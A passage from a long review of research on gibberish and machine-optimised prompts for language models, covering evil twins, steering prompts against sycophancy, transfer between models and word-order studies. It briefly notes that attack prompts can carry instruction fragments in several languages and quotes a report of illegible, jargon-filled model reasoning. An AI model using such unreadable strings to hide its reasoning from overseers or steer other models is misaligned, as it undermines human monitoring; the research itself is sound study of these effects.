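This counts against a separate mechanism, but the method could have missed a smaller set of features that matters only for gibberish. It ranks features by the raw difference between two averages, which favours features with large values. A feature that ranges from −50 to 50 can have a larger difference than one that ranges from −1 to 1, even if the second separates the prompts more reliably. Features with very large values may be important for all text, in which case removing them would damage both kinds of prompt equally.

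### Following the prediction from layer to layer

Melamed and colleagues also measured where in the model the two prompts become similar. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an earlier layer (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). This gives a probability for every possible next token, as if the model had stopped at that layer. They did this for both prompts in each pair and calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

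In the instruction-tuned models, the two prompts led to similar predictions in the early layers. The predictions gradually diverged in the middle layers, then converged sharply in the last few. In the base models, the predictions tended to differ more from the start, but they also converged near the end.

The researchers had searched for twins with the same output and discarded pairs that did not match well, so the predictions were bound to converge somewhat by the end. It is more informative that they converge only in the final layers. Through most of the model, the last token's activations point to different next tokens for the two prompts.

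The output step is designed for the final layer, and early layers may not yet contain a meaningful prediction. The two prompts could therefore look alike in early layers because neither has led to a clear guess. The measurement also lacks a comparison with two readable prompts that mean the same thing, which might diverge in the middle layers too.

Prompts can lead to the same prediction while their activations still differ. In the translation experiment with different separators, the next token was identical, but the smallest distance between the activations in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.69 at the first layer, 1.63 halfway through and 4.20 at the last layer. The increase may be because activations often grow larger with depth, but the difference did not disappear. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the injectivity proof to output probabilities,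 which would mean that even a very good twin almost never matches its original's probabilities exactly.

### Searching for prompts that move the model in a chosen direction

The experiments so far start with a gibberish prompt and examine its internal effects. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) instead chose an internal effect and searched for a prompt that produces it.

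One of their aims was to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. They began with examples that showed this behaviour and examples that did not, and recorded the model's activations on both. The difference between the two averages is a vector that points in the direction of sycophancy. Their first method, RESGA, looks for a prompt that moves the activations away from it:

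score = −(e · v) / length of e

Here v is the sycophancy vector and e is the last token's activations at a chosen layer. Suppose v is (2, 0) and e is (3, 4), which has length 5. Then e · v is 6, so the score is −1.2. If a different prompt changes e to (−3, 4), the score rises to 1.2.

The second method, SAEGA, builds the vector from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. SAEGA takes the 20 features whose activity differs most between the two sets of examples and combines their directions, giving more weight to those with larger differences.

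Both methods then use the same search, which keeps 100 prompts of eight tokens each and swaps tokens much as GCG does. The full objective subtracts a penalty for surprising text. The size of this penalty varies between prompts, so the search returns some that are more fluent and some that are more effective. The search attaches each candidate to a range of questions so that the final prompt does not depend on a single one.

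Saini and colleagues tested the prompts on three instruction-tuned models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. They tried to reduce sycophancy, false answers and a preference for short-term rewards. In each test, the model chose between given answers, and the score is the percentage of questions on which it preferred the undesirable answer. The first three columns of figures are for sycophancy, and the last is the average over all three tasks and models.

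| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Average, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 72.5 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 62.4 |
| Hand-written instruction | 70.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 55.5 |
| GCG, optimising the output | 55.8 | 73.5 | 58.7 | 53.6 |
| ProTeGi | 54.8 | 56.1 | 71.5 | 47.4 |
| RESGA | 49.9 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 45.8 |
| SAEGA | 49.8 | 50.0 | 70.7 | 46.4 |

RESGA and SAEGA had the lowest averages, but ProTeGi, in which GPT-4o criticises and rewrites prompts in ordinary language, was less than two points behind. When the researchers replaced the sycophancy vector with a random one, sycophancy scores returned to between 74% and 85%, close to those with no added prompt, so the result depended on the vector's direction.

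Most of the effective prompts were incoherent. One of SAEGA's prompts for Llama combined punctuation, the German word "geschichten" ("stories"), "in the code" and "Step2". Saini and colleagues measured how the prompts changed the probability of each possible output token. SAEGA's prompts against sycophancy made "Yes", "True" and "Agree" less likely and "However" and "But" more likely, so a string with no readable connection to disagreement can make words of disagreement more likely. Prompts against short-term thinking raised the probability of "Future", "Long" and "Wait".

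Other prompts worked simply by including an answer label. The sycophantic answer was often labelled "(A)", and some of RESGA's prompts included the other label, as in "apol al al b". Models tend to repeat tokens they have recently read, so this makes the model more likely to choose B whatever the question. Saini and colleagues point this out for RESGA, but one of SAEGA's prompts against short-term thinking, "Radi Answerologists: B You prefer", also contains a label.

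This makes the sycophancy scores harder to interpret. A score of 50% could mean that the model now ignores the user's opinion, but a model that answered at random would get the same score. The changes in word probabilities are better evidence that some of the prompts affect more than the choice of label.

The search also worked when it started from a readable sentence. It changed "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully.", which had a sycophancy score of 71.2%, into "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which scored 51.7%. A prompt that is almost English could therefore meet the internal objective about as well as gibberish.

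### A separate pathway or ordinary processing?

The low overlap in neurons looks less remarkable next to a comparison of two kinds of readable prompt. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models the same task either as an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or as a series of solved examples. They then looked for the attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) that contributed most to the right answer. To score a head, they copied its average activity from successful prompts into a run with an uninformative prompt and measured how much the right answer's probability rose.

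Of the 20 most important attention heads for each kind of prompt, only 7 were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. By the formula used for the neurons, the overlap is 21% and 11%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Kervadec and colleagues, which cover all active neurons rather than a few selected heads. Even so, two readable prompts for the same task can rely on largely different parts of a model, so low overlap does not imply that gibberish has a special pathway. The shared heads also tended to be in later layers, broadly like the late convergence of evil twins.

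The experiments with RESGA and SAEGA also suggest that gibberish and ordinary text share much of their processing. The researchers calculated the sycophancy vector from readable examples, and gibberish that moved the activations away from it made the model less sycophantic on most measures. A vector found with ordinary text would predict the effects of gibberish poorly if the model processed the two separately. SAEGA's prompts also activated between 50 and 60 of the autoencoder's features per token, compared with about 50 for the unmodified model and more than 150 when the vector was added directly to the activations without a prompt.

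A training experiment by Duan and colleagues gives further support. They trained three base models on a small instruction-tuning dataset whose instructions had been replaced with gibberish versions. On a standard test of ordinary requests, these models won between 47% and 52% of comparisons with models trained on the original instructions. So what they learned from gibberish carried over to normal language, although they may have learned much of it from the responses, which were still in English.

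Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni later moved towards this view. *Evil twins are not that evil*, which they co-wrote, concludes that gibberish prompts "emerge naturally from the way LMs process linguistic inputs in general". The paper bases this conclusion on deleting, replacing and shuffling tokens, but does not re-examine the activations that had suggested a separate pathway.

The evidence suggests that the model processes gibberish in much the same way as other text. Its internal state differs noticeably between gibberish and English, but no experiment has found a component that gibberish depends on and English does not. Gibberish prompts also depend on what the model learned in training. When Kervadec and colleagues used AutoPrompt to find prompts for untrained copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights, the models still answered almost every question wrong.

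It is still unclear how the middle layers turn a string like "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" into a question about continents. Researchers could investigate this by copying activations from a gibberish prompt into a run with its readable equivalent, layer by layer, to see when the output changes. The overlap between gibberish and human-written prompts tended to be higher in OPT-1.3b than in OPT-350m. Larger models may process the two kinds of prompt more similarly, but two small models are not enough to establish a trend.

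## Why do some gibberish prompts work on other models?

A gibberish prompt found by searching on one model sometimes works on another model that wasn't used in the search. Researchers call this transfer. It needs an explanation, since a prompt that relied on an accident in one model's weights should fail on other models.

One explanation is that training leads all models to give certain strings the same meaning, which people cannot read. The other is that the strings keep fragments of ordinary language, which any model trained on similar text can use. If the fragments are responsible, transfer should depend on how much ordinary language is left in the string, whereas under the first explanation a string with no recognisable words could transfer as well as any other.

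### The idea of a secret language

The idea that models have a language of their own drew press attention in 2022 because of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked it for pictures containing text, such as two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The text looked like nonsense, but when they used it as prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Some phrases could be combined, and one combined prompt sometimes produced birds eating bugs.

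The vocabulary was not very consistent. The phrase for bugs produced bugs or pests in only about half of the images, and Daras and Dimakis struggled to find other reliable phrases. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst quoted in The Independent, argued that the words of a real language should keep their meaning in more complex prompts, but when he added "3d render" to a prompt, the result was "sea-related things, not bugs".

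The phrase for birds may be a garbled version of real words. The Conversation pointed out that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name for the swift family, and Melamed and colleagues cite a suggestion that the phrase also resembles Ploceidae, the weaver birds. DALL-E 2 splits unfamiliar words into shorter tokens, so pieces of these names could be enough to make it generate birds.

Deng and colleagues borrowed the term "secret language" for the patterns in RLPrompt's prompts, but noted that they had not looked closely at them. People have since applied similar terms to text that models write for themselves. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes illegible reasoning, full of invented jargon and emojis, in a few training environments. The quoted sample appears to be about a card game, and entries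 such as "K♣→t2" look like shorthand for moves. Belshaw thinks this is closer to compression than to a language.

### RLPrompt's prompts on other models

Deng and colleagues tested whether two-token prompts for judging film reviews transfer between models. They learned prompts on seven models and tried each model's prompts on all seven. Each column of the table is the model on which they learned the prompts, and each row is the model that classified the reviews. The original figure's caption mixes up these roles, but its axis labels and the paper's text make them clear. Each entry is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

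| Used on | Learned on distilRoBERTa | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | distilGPT-2 | GPT-2-small | GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilRoBERTa | 78.5 | 71.3 | 76.8 | 73.1 | 79.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 79.5 | 88.2 | 84.6 | 77.5 | 80.9 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.2 | 89.9 | 90.7 | 82.5 | 86.7 | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| distilGPT-2 | 65.5 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 65.5 |
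| GPT-2-small | 59.3 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2-medium | 61.4 | 83.2 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-2-large | 59.8 | 87.8 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 88.1 |

Prompts optimised on RoBERTa-base scored 88.2 on that model and 89.9 on RoBERTa-large. They also scored 87.8 on GPT-2-large, almost as high as prompts optimised on GPT-2-large itself, even though RoBERTa is trained to fill in masked words and GPT-2 to predict the next word. Deng and colleagues conclude that different models have "grasped shared structures for prompting".

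They also report that prompts from larger models often lose much of their accuracy on smaller ones. Prompts from GPT-2-large, for instance, fell from 88.1 to 65.5 on distilGPT-2. But distilGPT-2's own prompts reached only 72.2, so most of the fall is due to the smaller model being worse at the task. It is fairer to compare transferred prompts with those learned on the model using them. By this measure, prompts moved to a smaller model in the same family scored an average of 4.6 points lower, and prompts moved to a larger one 6.8 points lower. The grid therefore gives little reason to think that prompts transfer better to larger models.

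Across the whole grid, prompts borrowed from another model fell short by 6.5 points on average. Those from distilRoBERTa fell short by 16.5 points and scored only 59.8 on GPT-2-large, where guessing would give about 50.

Two-token prompts are among the least strange that RLPrompt finds. One for RoBERTa-large was "VERY Absolutely", which fits before "great" or "terrible" for any model that has learned English. That is enough to explain why a prompt like this works on other models, without supposing that they share a secret code.

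The grid also does not show how well each model does with no prompt. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), which introduced the PEZ search, includes that baseline for the same kind of task. Prompts learned on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of four larger models by between 4 and 13 points. The biggest gain was on OPT-6.7B, from 58.7% to 71.7%, compared with a 7-point gain on GPT-2 Large itself.

Adding a small penalty for unnatural text raised the transferred scores by at most about 2 points, and the differences were within the margin of error. FluentPrompt, another method that favours fluent prompts, left OPT-2.7B slightly less accurate than it was with no prompt. These results are only weak evidence that fluency helps transfer.

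The same paper also searched for prompts that describe a picture, using CLIP, a model that matches text with images. For a picture of a campfire under the night sky, the prompt contained "campfire" and "milkyway" among its gibberish. Longer prompts always matched the picture better according to CLIP, but the image generator Stable Diffusion did best with prompts of about 16 tokens. The extra tokens apparently fit quirks specific to CLIP and did not help on other models.

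### Evil twins on other chat models

Melamed and colleagues gave 13 other models 100 evil twins, each built to reproduce Vicuna-7B's responses to an ordinary prompt. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 3 by how well it answered the original prompt. The twins earned the top rating 71 times on Vicuna-7B itself, 75 times on Gemini Pro, 62 times on GPT-4 and 36 times on Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku was the only model on which fewer than half of the twins earned the top rating.

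These models are from 2023 and 2024, but the result is still striking because the search used only Vicuna. The wording of the strings may explain why they work on other models. For "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI", the search found a string containing "Hay jy problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI". "Hay" is Spanish for "there is", "которы" is most of the Russian word for "which", and "vil" is Danish for "will". Much of the string can therefore be read as a broken sentence in several languages, meaning "there is a problem which will be caused by using AI". A model trained on multilingual text could plausibly recover the request. *Evil twins are not that evil* mentions a similar observation, that some prompts for attacking models include pieces of instructions in different languages.

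The search also began from GPT-4's readable guess at each prompt, which made ordinary words more likely to remain in the final prompt. Melamed and colleagues did not test the recognisable words on their own, so it is unclear how much the other tokens contributed.

Models can also respond usefully to unoptimised prompts in badly damaged English. *How Important is \`Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) added so many typing errors to a translation request that it began "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Models still often gave valid translations, but the task was easy to guess because the names of the two languages and the sentence to translate remained legible. Sometimes the models returned an error message or asked for clarification instead. If some chat models also responded to the evil twins in these ways, their ratings would understate how much of the request they could recover.

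### Does the size of the model matter?

Melamed and colleagues also tested transfer between Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. They measured how much a twin's KL divergence from its original prompt grew when they moved it to another model. Twins from larger models transferred very well to smaller ones, but twins from smaller models did worse on larger ones. Deng and colleagues reported the opposite, though their grid is compatible with this result once we allow for the lower accuracy of small models.

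Rakotonirina and colleagues found that, across 15 models, AutoPrompt's prompts for completing facts tended to transfer worse when they came from a larger model. The correlation between the source model's size and the drop in accuracy was 0.6. They had no clear explanation for this pattern. This experiment and those above used different tasks and search methods, and together they show no consistent effect of model size.

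### Prompts with more real words

Rakotonirina and colleagues describe the overall transfer of AutoPrompt's prompts as "quite poor". BERT-base answered 50.1% of the questions correctly with the prompts optimised for it. The same prompts averaged 26.9% over all 15 models, including BERT-base. A program that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact would have matched that average.

They then changed the search so that one model proposed new tokens and a second model chose between the results. With BERT-base proposing and T5-large choosing, the average rose to 29.5%. On T5-large, these prompts scored 44.5%, compared with 42.0% for prompts found using T5-large alone. But pairing BERT-base with GPT-2-medium barely helped, and pairing T5-large with GPT-2-medium gave worse results than using T5-large alone.

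The prompts that transferred best contained more real English words. About 86.0% of the words in the BERT and T5 prompts were real, compared with 81.7% for BERT alone and 99.4% for hand-written prompts. A plausible reason is that AutoPrompt can join word pieces into strings such as "slalomgraphers", which another model may split into different tokens. A real word is more likely to be useful however a model splits it.

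However, real words are not enough to make a prompt transfer well. The prompts from BERT and GPT-2 had the highest share of real words, 88.6%, but transferred hardly better than those from BERT alone. Rakotonirina and colleagues also expected the best-transferring prompts to be closer in meaning to hand-written ones, but these prompts were less close than BERT's. Closeness in meaning did correlate with accuracy on the model used in the search, at above 0.9. So meaning seems to help a prompt work on that model, but this experiment does not show that it helps the prompt transfer.

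An optimised prompt can suit one model too closely to transfer well, even when a person can read it. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) optimised prompts for eight current models and tested each one on the other models. The prompt found for Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models on chess puzzles, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. The prompt found for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gave its own model the largest gain of any prompt but made five of the other seven models worse. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports poor transfer too, for prompts that have nothing to do with the task.

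### Searching for a string that models can translate back

Duan and colleagues make the strongest case that gibberish has a meaning that models share. They define an unnatural language as strings that look like noise to people but that language models can still understand. Their search looks for a gibberish version of a passage that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, can turn back into the original:

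the string x that maximises the sum of log P(passage | x, request), over all models and requests

The request is an instruction such as "Translate the above sentences into natural languages". The search works as follows:

1. Shuffle the words of the passage and insert exclamation marks at random.
2. For each model, split the string into tokens and use the gradient to list promising replacements at every position.
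3. Make a batch of candidates, each with one token replaced, and turn them back into plain text so that both models can read them.
4. Score every candidate on both models, keep the best and repeat from step 2.

One passage was "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." Its gibberish version keeps "stock", "price", "last", "Inc." and "20%", surrounded by bits of code and German. It omits "increased", so a model has to infer the word from the other tokens. When asked to translate such strings back, models reproduced the original exactly in 56% of cases for short invented facts and 66% for simple maths problems.

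Duan and colleagues then asked ordinary English questions about the gibberish passages. One set contained 100 facts about invented companies and people, so models could not answer from memory. The other contained 100 fairly easy maths problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from five models not used in the search. "Shuffled" is the string from step 1, before any optimisation.

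| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: gibberish | Maths: original | Maths: shuffled | Maths: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Average | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

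The gibberish did much better than the shuffled words, so the search added something useful, and the benefit extended beyond the two models that guided it. On maths, these five models scored 54% with the gibberish, against 31% for the two search models. This is what we would expect if the strings are damaged English that a stronger model is better at repairing. Llama-3-70B did much better than the smaller Llama-3-8B on both sets of questions.

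Base models could use the strings too. After eight solved examples in ordinary English, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B answered 38% and 42% of the gibberish maths problems correctly, about half their scores on the original problems. The ability therefore does not depend on chat training, where a model might learn to cope with badly written requests.

Duan and colleagues also compared their strings with passages from which they had deleted the least influential tokens. Llama-3-70B solved at most 28% of the maths problems in this form. But this does not fairly test whether keywords are enough, because deletion can remove facts needed for the answer. One problem is about seven starfish with 5 arms each and a seastar with 14. The version that keeps 70% of the tokens omits the 14, so nobody could solve it, while the gibberish version keeps all three numbers.

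### Training on gibberish instructions

If gibberish carries meaning, a model should be able to learn from it. Duan and colleagues trained three base models on gibberish versions of the instructions in LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. These models won about half of their head-to-head comparisons with models trained on the original instructions.

To find out how much of this came from the answers alone, Duan and colleagues trained more models on the same answers, some with random tokens as instructions and some with no instructions. They report that the models trained on gibberish beat both controls by a large margin in the head-to-head comparisons. The table shows the scores on MixEval, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning.

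| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Gibberish | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| None | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |

For the two smaller models, training with no instructions came within about 3 points of training with gibberish. The nearly equal results from gibberish and ordinary instructions are therefore little evidence of what those models got from the gibberish. The 12-point gap between gibberish and no instructions for Llama-3-70B is much better evidence that the content of the gibberish mattered.

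Another experiment suggests that the strings share patterns a model can learn. Models trained on gibberish maths problems solved 31.8% of new gibberish problems, while models trained on the same problems in English solved 20.6%. The gibberish-trained models may have learned something like the rules of a code. They may also have learned which kinds of tokens to ignore, since the same search produced the training and test strings and probably left similar useless tokens in both.

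### Picking out keywords and putting them in order

Duan and colleagues propose that models process these strings by first picking out the relevant words and then inferring how they relate to each other.

To test the first stage, they deleted each token in turn and measured how much this changed Llama-3-8B's final-layer activations at the last position. Tokens that also appeared in the original passage generally had a larger effect than the others, which supports the idea that the model relies mostly on them.

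The evidence for reordering is weaker. Duan and colleagues translated activations from the middle layers into tokens, using a method much like the logit lens. They give two examples, with the noise tokens removed. In one, the original text states that Brandon sold 86 geckos last year and twice that many the year before. The scrambled version begins "twice geckos year before last sold", and the decoded tokens begin "brandon He sold he 86 sold twice". The name now comes before the verb, but the words are still jumbled.

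They also found that the activations for the gibberish and the original became more similar as the model read the question that followed. They take this as a sign that the question helps the model organise the keywords. However, the question was the same in both cases, and reading identical tokens could by itself make the activations more similar. Repeating the measurement with an unrelated passage would show how much of the effect comes from the question alone.

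The maths results are better evidence that models recover some of the structure, because a correct answer usually depends on matching numbers to the right objects. But the search may have made this matching easier by moving related words closer together.

### What "unnatural language" means

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably contain tokens from the original passage. They also tried starting the search without the original words and banning them as replacements, and report that performance was "significantly sub-optimal". They give no figures, but this experiment is the most direct test of the two explanations. If models shared a code separate from ordinary language, the search should have been able to find a string in that code that conveyed the passage without using its words. It did not find one that worked well, though Duan and colleagues suggest that a better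 search might.

"Language" is therefore a misleading name for these strings. Words in a language keep their meaning from one sentence to the next, so a person who knows them can write something new. Duan and colleagues' search builds each string separately from a particular passage, and they identify no hidden vocabulary shared between strings. Their "unnatural languages" are better understood as ordinary text that a search has scrambled and padded while keeping enough of it for a model to reconstruct the meaning. Duan and colleagues are right in their title that the strings contain information models can use, and most of it seems to come from the original text.

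Surviving fragments of English explain most of the transfer in these experiments, but perhaps not all of it. Models trained on similar text could also share associations that people would not notice, and a search could exploit these without using any obvious keyword. Melamed and colleagues leave open how different models represent the prompts that transfer between them. Nobody has reported whether "imentariesariesaryary", RLPrompt's prompt for sorting news stories, works on models other than RoBERTa-large. If it did, English fragments would be a much less convincing explanation.

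## Do models need grammar and meaning to use an ordinary instruction?

Gibberish prompts show that a model can produce the right output without a grammatical request, but they cannot support the separate claim that models pay no attention to grammar.

### Not needing grammar and not using it

People can understand the telegram "MOTHER ILL COME HOME" without most of the grammar of a normal sentence, but they rely on grammar to tell "The dog bit the man" from "The man bit the dog". Similarly, a model could manage without grammar and still use it when it is there.

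Consider these two requests:

- Translate the French word "pain" into English.
- Translate the English word "pain" into French.

The correct translation of "pain" is "bread" from French to English and "douleur" from English to French. Requests for these two translations can contain the same words in a different order, so a model that ignored word order would have to treat them alike. A model could translate an unmistakably French word such as "chien" as "dog" even if the prompt were just "French chien English". That would show that it did not need grammar for this word, but would not show how it handles "pain".

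Researchers test whether a model needs grammar by removing the grammar and checking whether the model still succeeds. Testing whether it uses grammar requires changing the grammar in a way that changes the right answer, then checking whether the output changes to match. Experiments with gibberish prompts test only whether the model needs grammar. A gibberish string has little grammar for the model to use or ignore, and the search kept the string because it worked anyway. Deleting words from ordinary Wikipedia passages has the same limitation when the continuation is easy to guess from the remaining words.

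A model could respond to the meanings of individual words without working out what the whole instruction means, so these two kinds of meaning also need to be distinguished.

### Instructions for the wrong task

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether it matters which task an instruction describes. They used natural language inference, in which a model reads two pieces of text and decides whether the second follows from the first. They wrote more than 30 templates, which are fixed wordings placed around the two texts. Some described the task correctly, some described a different task, some contained an unrelated sentence, and some added no words.

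They trained most of the models on between 4 and 256 solved examples written in one of these templates. For the largest version of GPT-3, they put 16 solved examples in the prompt instead, because OpenAI did not let outside users train it. The table shows the median percentage of correct answers. T0 and T0++ were instruction-tuned without any inference tasks.

| Template | Example of added text | ALBERT, 32 examples | T0 (3B), 32 examples | T0++ (11B), 16 examples | GPT-3 (175B), 16 examples |
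|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that | 70.2 | 75.5 | 83.2 | 65.3 |
| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. | 72.9 | 76.0 | 82.7 | 61.0 |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as | 65.2 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 65.0 |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? | 70.8 | 72.6 | 80.5 | 61.7 |
| No added text | – | 63.2 | 69.7 | 75.1 | below 50 |

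When the models had solved examples, none of the eight that Webson and Pavlick tested did significantly better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones. But seven of the eight did significantly better with an instructive template than with no added text, and six did better with instructive templates than with at least one of the two kinds of misleading template.

Some of the benefit of the irrelevant templates came from punctuation. These templates put the second text in quotation marks and ended with a question mark. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, accuracy fell substantially for ALBERT and T0. The marks may have helped by showing where the second text began and that it was the part to judge.

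The solved examples weaken the test because they already show the model what to do. A person who had seen 32 of them might also stop reading the instruction. The results without examples are therefore more informative. Most models barely did better than guessing there, but the instruction-tuned ones could do the task. T0++, which had the most instruction tuning, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other kind.

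Even so, T0++ scored 78% when prompted to judge whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. Nearly all the texts were grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would have scored only 52.7%. T0++ was apparently doing the inference task regardless of the instruction.

Webson and Pavlick also varied the words the model had to answer with. ALBERT's median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 percentage points higher when "yes" meant that the second text followed from the first than when "no" meant this. T0 learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog" as answers. The meaning of the answer words clearly affected these models, and it mattered more than the meaning of the instruction.

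### How people respond to the same instructions

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant and misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with paid participants in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* Each participant saw one test question, then a few control questions. The researchers chose the misleading questions so that the instructed task and the inference task always had different answers.

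One question gave a text explaining that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, then asked whether the text shared lots of similar words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". A participant who compares the words would answer yes, while one who judges whether the sentence follows from the text would answer no.

People responded to irrelevant instructions much as the models did. When one template inserted a remark about how annoying inflections are, people still did the inference task correctly 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. In the earlier paper, Webson and Pavlick had found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% with this remark in place of an instruction. The later study used easier questions, but its result still shows that doing well with an irrelevant instruction isn't evidence that a model uses language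 in an unhuman way.

Given misleading instructions, people generally did the task they were asked to do, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but its behaviour varied a lot between instructions. When asked whether two texts had the same meaning, it treated every question as an inference task, whereas people consistently compared the meanings. There were only five questions for each misleading instruction, so the results for individual instructions are rough.

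### Have newer models stopped ignoring instructions?

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, applied a similar idea to instruction-tuned Qwen models of several sizes. They gave the models familiar tasks with instructions that conflicted with the usual way of doing them, then scored the answers as if the instructions had been normal, so a model that ignored the unusual instructions would score higher than one that obeyed them. The small models were competent at the tasks but routinely ignored the unusual instructions. Larger models generally obeyed more often, though not on every task and dataset.

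*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models have problems with even very simple instructions. Changing only the style of the labels on the answer options, which has no bearing on the question, significantly reduced their accuracy. The models also often scored below chance when they received an instruction without the question it normally accompanied. The paper traces their preference for certain labels to the base models, which suggests that the preference came from the original training and that instruction tuning did not remove it.

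Instruction tuning and larger size both seem to help, but a model's success on a familiar task is poor evidence that it used the instruction. The most useful tests are those where following the instruction leads to a different answer from the one the model usually gives.

### Shuffling the words

Other experiments keep the same words but change their order. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled the words in inference questions and found that the leading models of the time largely gave the same labels as they had for the originals. Sometimes a model got a shuffled question right after getting the original wrong. Human experts did far worse than RoBERTa on the shuffled questions.

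A second study led by Sinha, *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), shuffled the words within each sentence of the text that masked models first learn language from. It concludes that these models succeed largely because they learn which words tend to occur together, and probably not because they learn syntax. For instance, a model could learn from shuffled text that "doctor" and "hospital" are related, because the two words would still appear in the same sentences.

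Many inference questions can be answered from little more than the words in the two texts. If the first text is about a woman playing a guitar on stage and the second is about a woman playing an instrument, the answer is fairly obvious even if word order is ignored. A model can therefore do well on this task without using grammar, and may never learn to rely on it.

Other researchers replied that shuffled text still contains some information about order, and that models do need order for some sentences. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) summarises part of this debate. One issue is that if researchers shuffle whole words before splitting them into tokens, the pieces of each long word stay in their normal order, so a model can still learn that order matters.

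Researchers have also studied how BERT identifies the subject and object of a sentence. The words alone are often enough, because a cook can peel a potato but a potato cannot peel a cook. They are not enough for "The cook thanked the waiter", where either person could be the subject. Kallini and colleagues take this work to suggest that BERT may not always do well with the words alone.

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, trained models to identify shuffled text as invalid, which made them significantly more sensitive to word order. This suggests that the models' earlier insensitivity came at least partly from their training and was not a fixed limit of this type of model.

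Newer models can also extract a lot from shuffled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models written reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and measured how often they could get the answer from it. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% when the words of the reasoning were shuffled. It fell to between 0% and 3% when random words replaced them, which was no better than with no reasoning.

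The words therefore mattered a great deal here, and their order much less. But finished reasoning often contains the answer or the last few numbers needed to calculate it, and a model can find these in shuffled text. Understanding the original problem is harder without word order. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, shuffling the words of simple maths problems greatly reduced accuracy.

### Deleting tokens from solved examples

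The evidence so far comes mainly from damaged inputs and badly chosen instructions. PromptQuine, Wang and colleagues' program for shortening solved examples, starts with a good prompt and makes it ungrammatical to improve it.

Wang and colleagues first tried a simpler method, which they call TAPruning:

1. Start with a prompt containing one solved example for each possible label, and measure its accuracy on 200 other examples.
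2. Go through the prompt from left to right, trying to delete one token at a time.
3. Keep a deletion if it improves on the best accuracy so far, or reduces it only slightly. For example, the program may accept any prompt with at least 96% of the best accuracy.
4. Repeat until no more deletions are acceptable, then return the best prompt found along the way.

Accepting slightly worse prompts in step 3 helps because two deletions together can improve a prompt even if the first alone makes it worse. The method still gets stuck, and deleting tokens in a different order leads to a different prompt with a different accuracy.

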